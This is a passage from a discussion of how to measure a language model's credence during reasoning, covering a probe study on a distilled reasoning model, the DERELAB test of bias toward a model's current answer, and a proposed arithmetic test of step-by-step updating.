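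*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a problem for measuring credence with probes. The experimenters trained a probe to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four-option questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe was right 29 per cent of the time, little better than the 27 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, the probe's output matched that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent. A control test failed in this setting, so the paper presents these figures only as a description of one model. If the pattern is common, a researcher who treats such a probe's output as the model's credence would record a swing whenever the model brings up another option, and would find excess movement in a model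 whose credence might be steady.

*DERELAB* (2026) uses a different design, which separates a bad first answer from bad reasoning afterwards. A model answers a reasoning problem and then receives further statements, each known to strengthen the conclusion, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The test compares the model's accuracy on statements that favour its current answer with its accuracy on those that count against it. If it is more accurate on the favourable ones, it is biased towards what it already believes, however good its first answer was.

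The statements come from outside, so this tests learning, not pure deliberation. Arithmetic could provide a similar test of deliberation. A model that has worked out only that a number near 1,000 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 should have credence 0.54 that the number is prime. If it then divides by 7 and finds a remainder, its credence should rise to 0.633. If it finds no remainder, its credence should fall to 0. A model that moved to 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second would be wrong by a known amount each time, and the experimenter could identify which step of its thinking was at fault.
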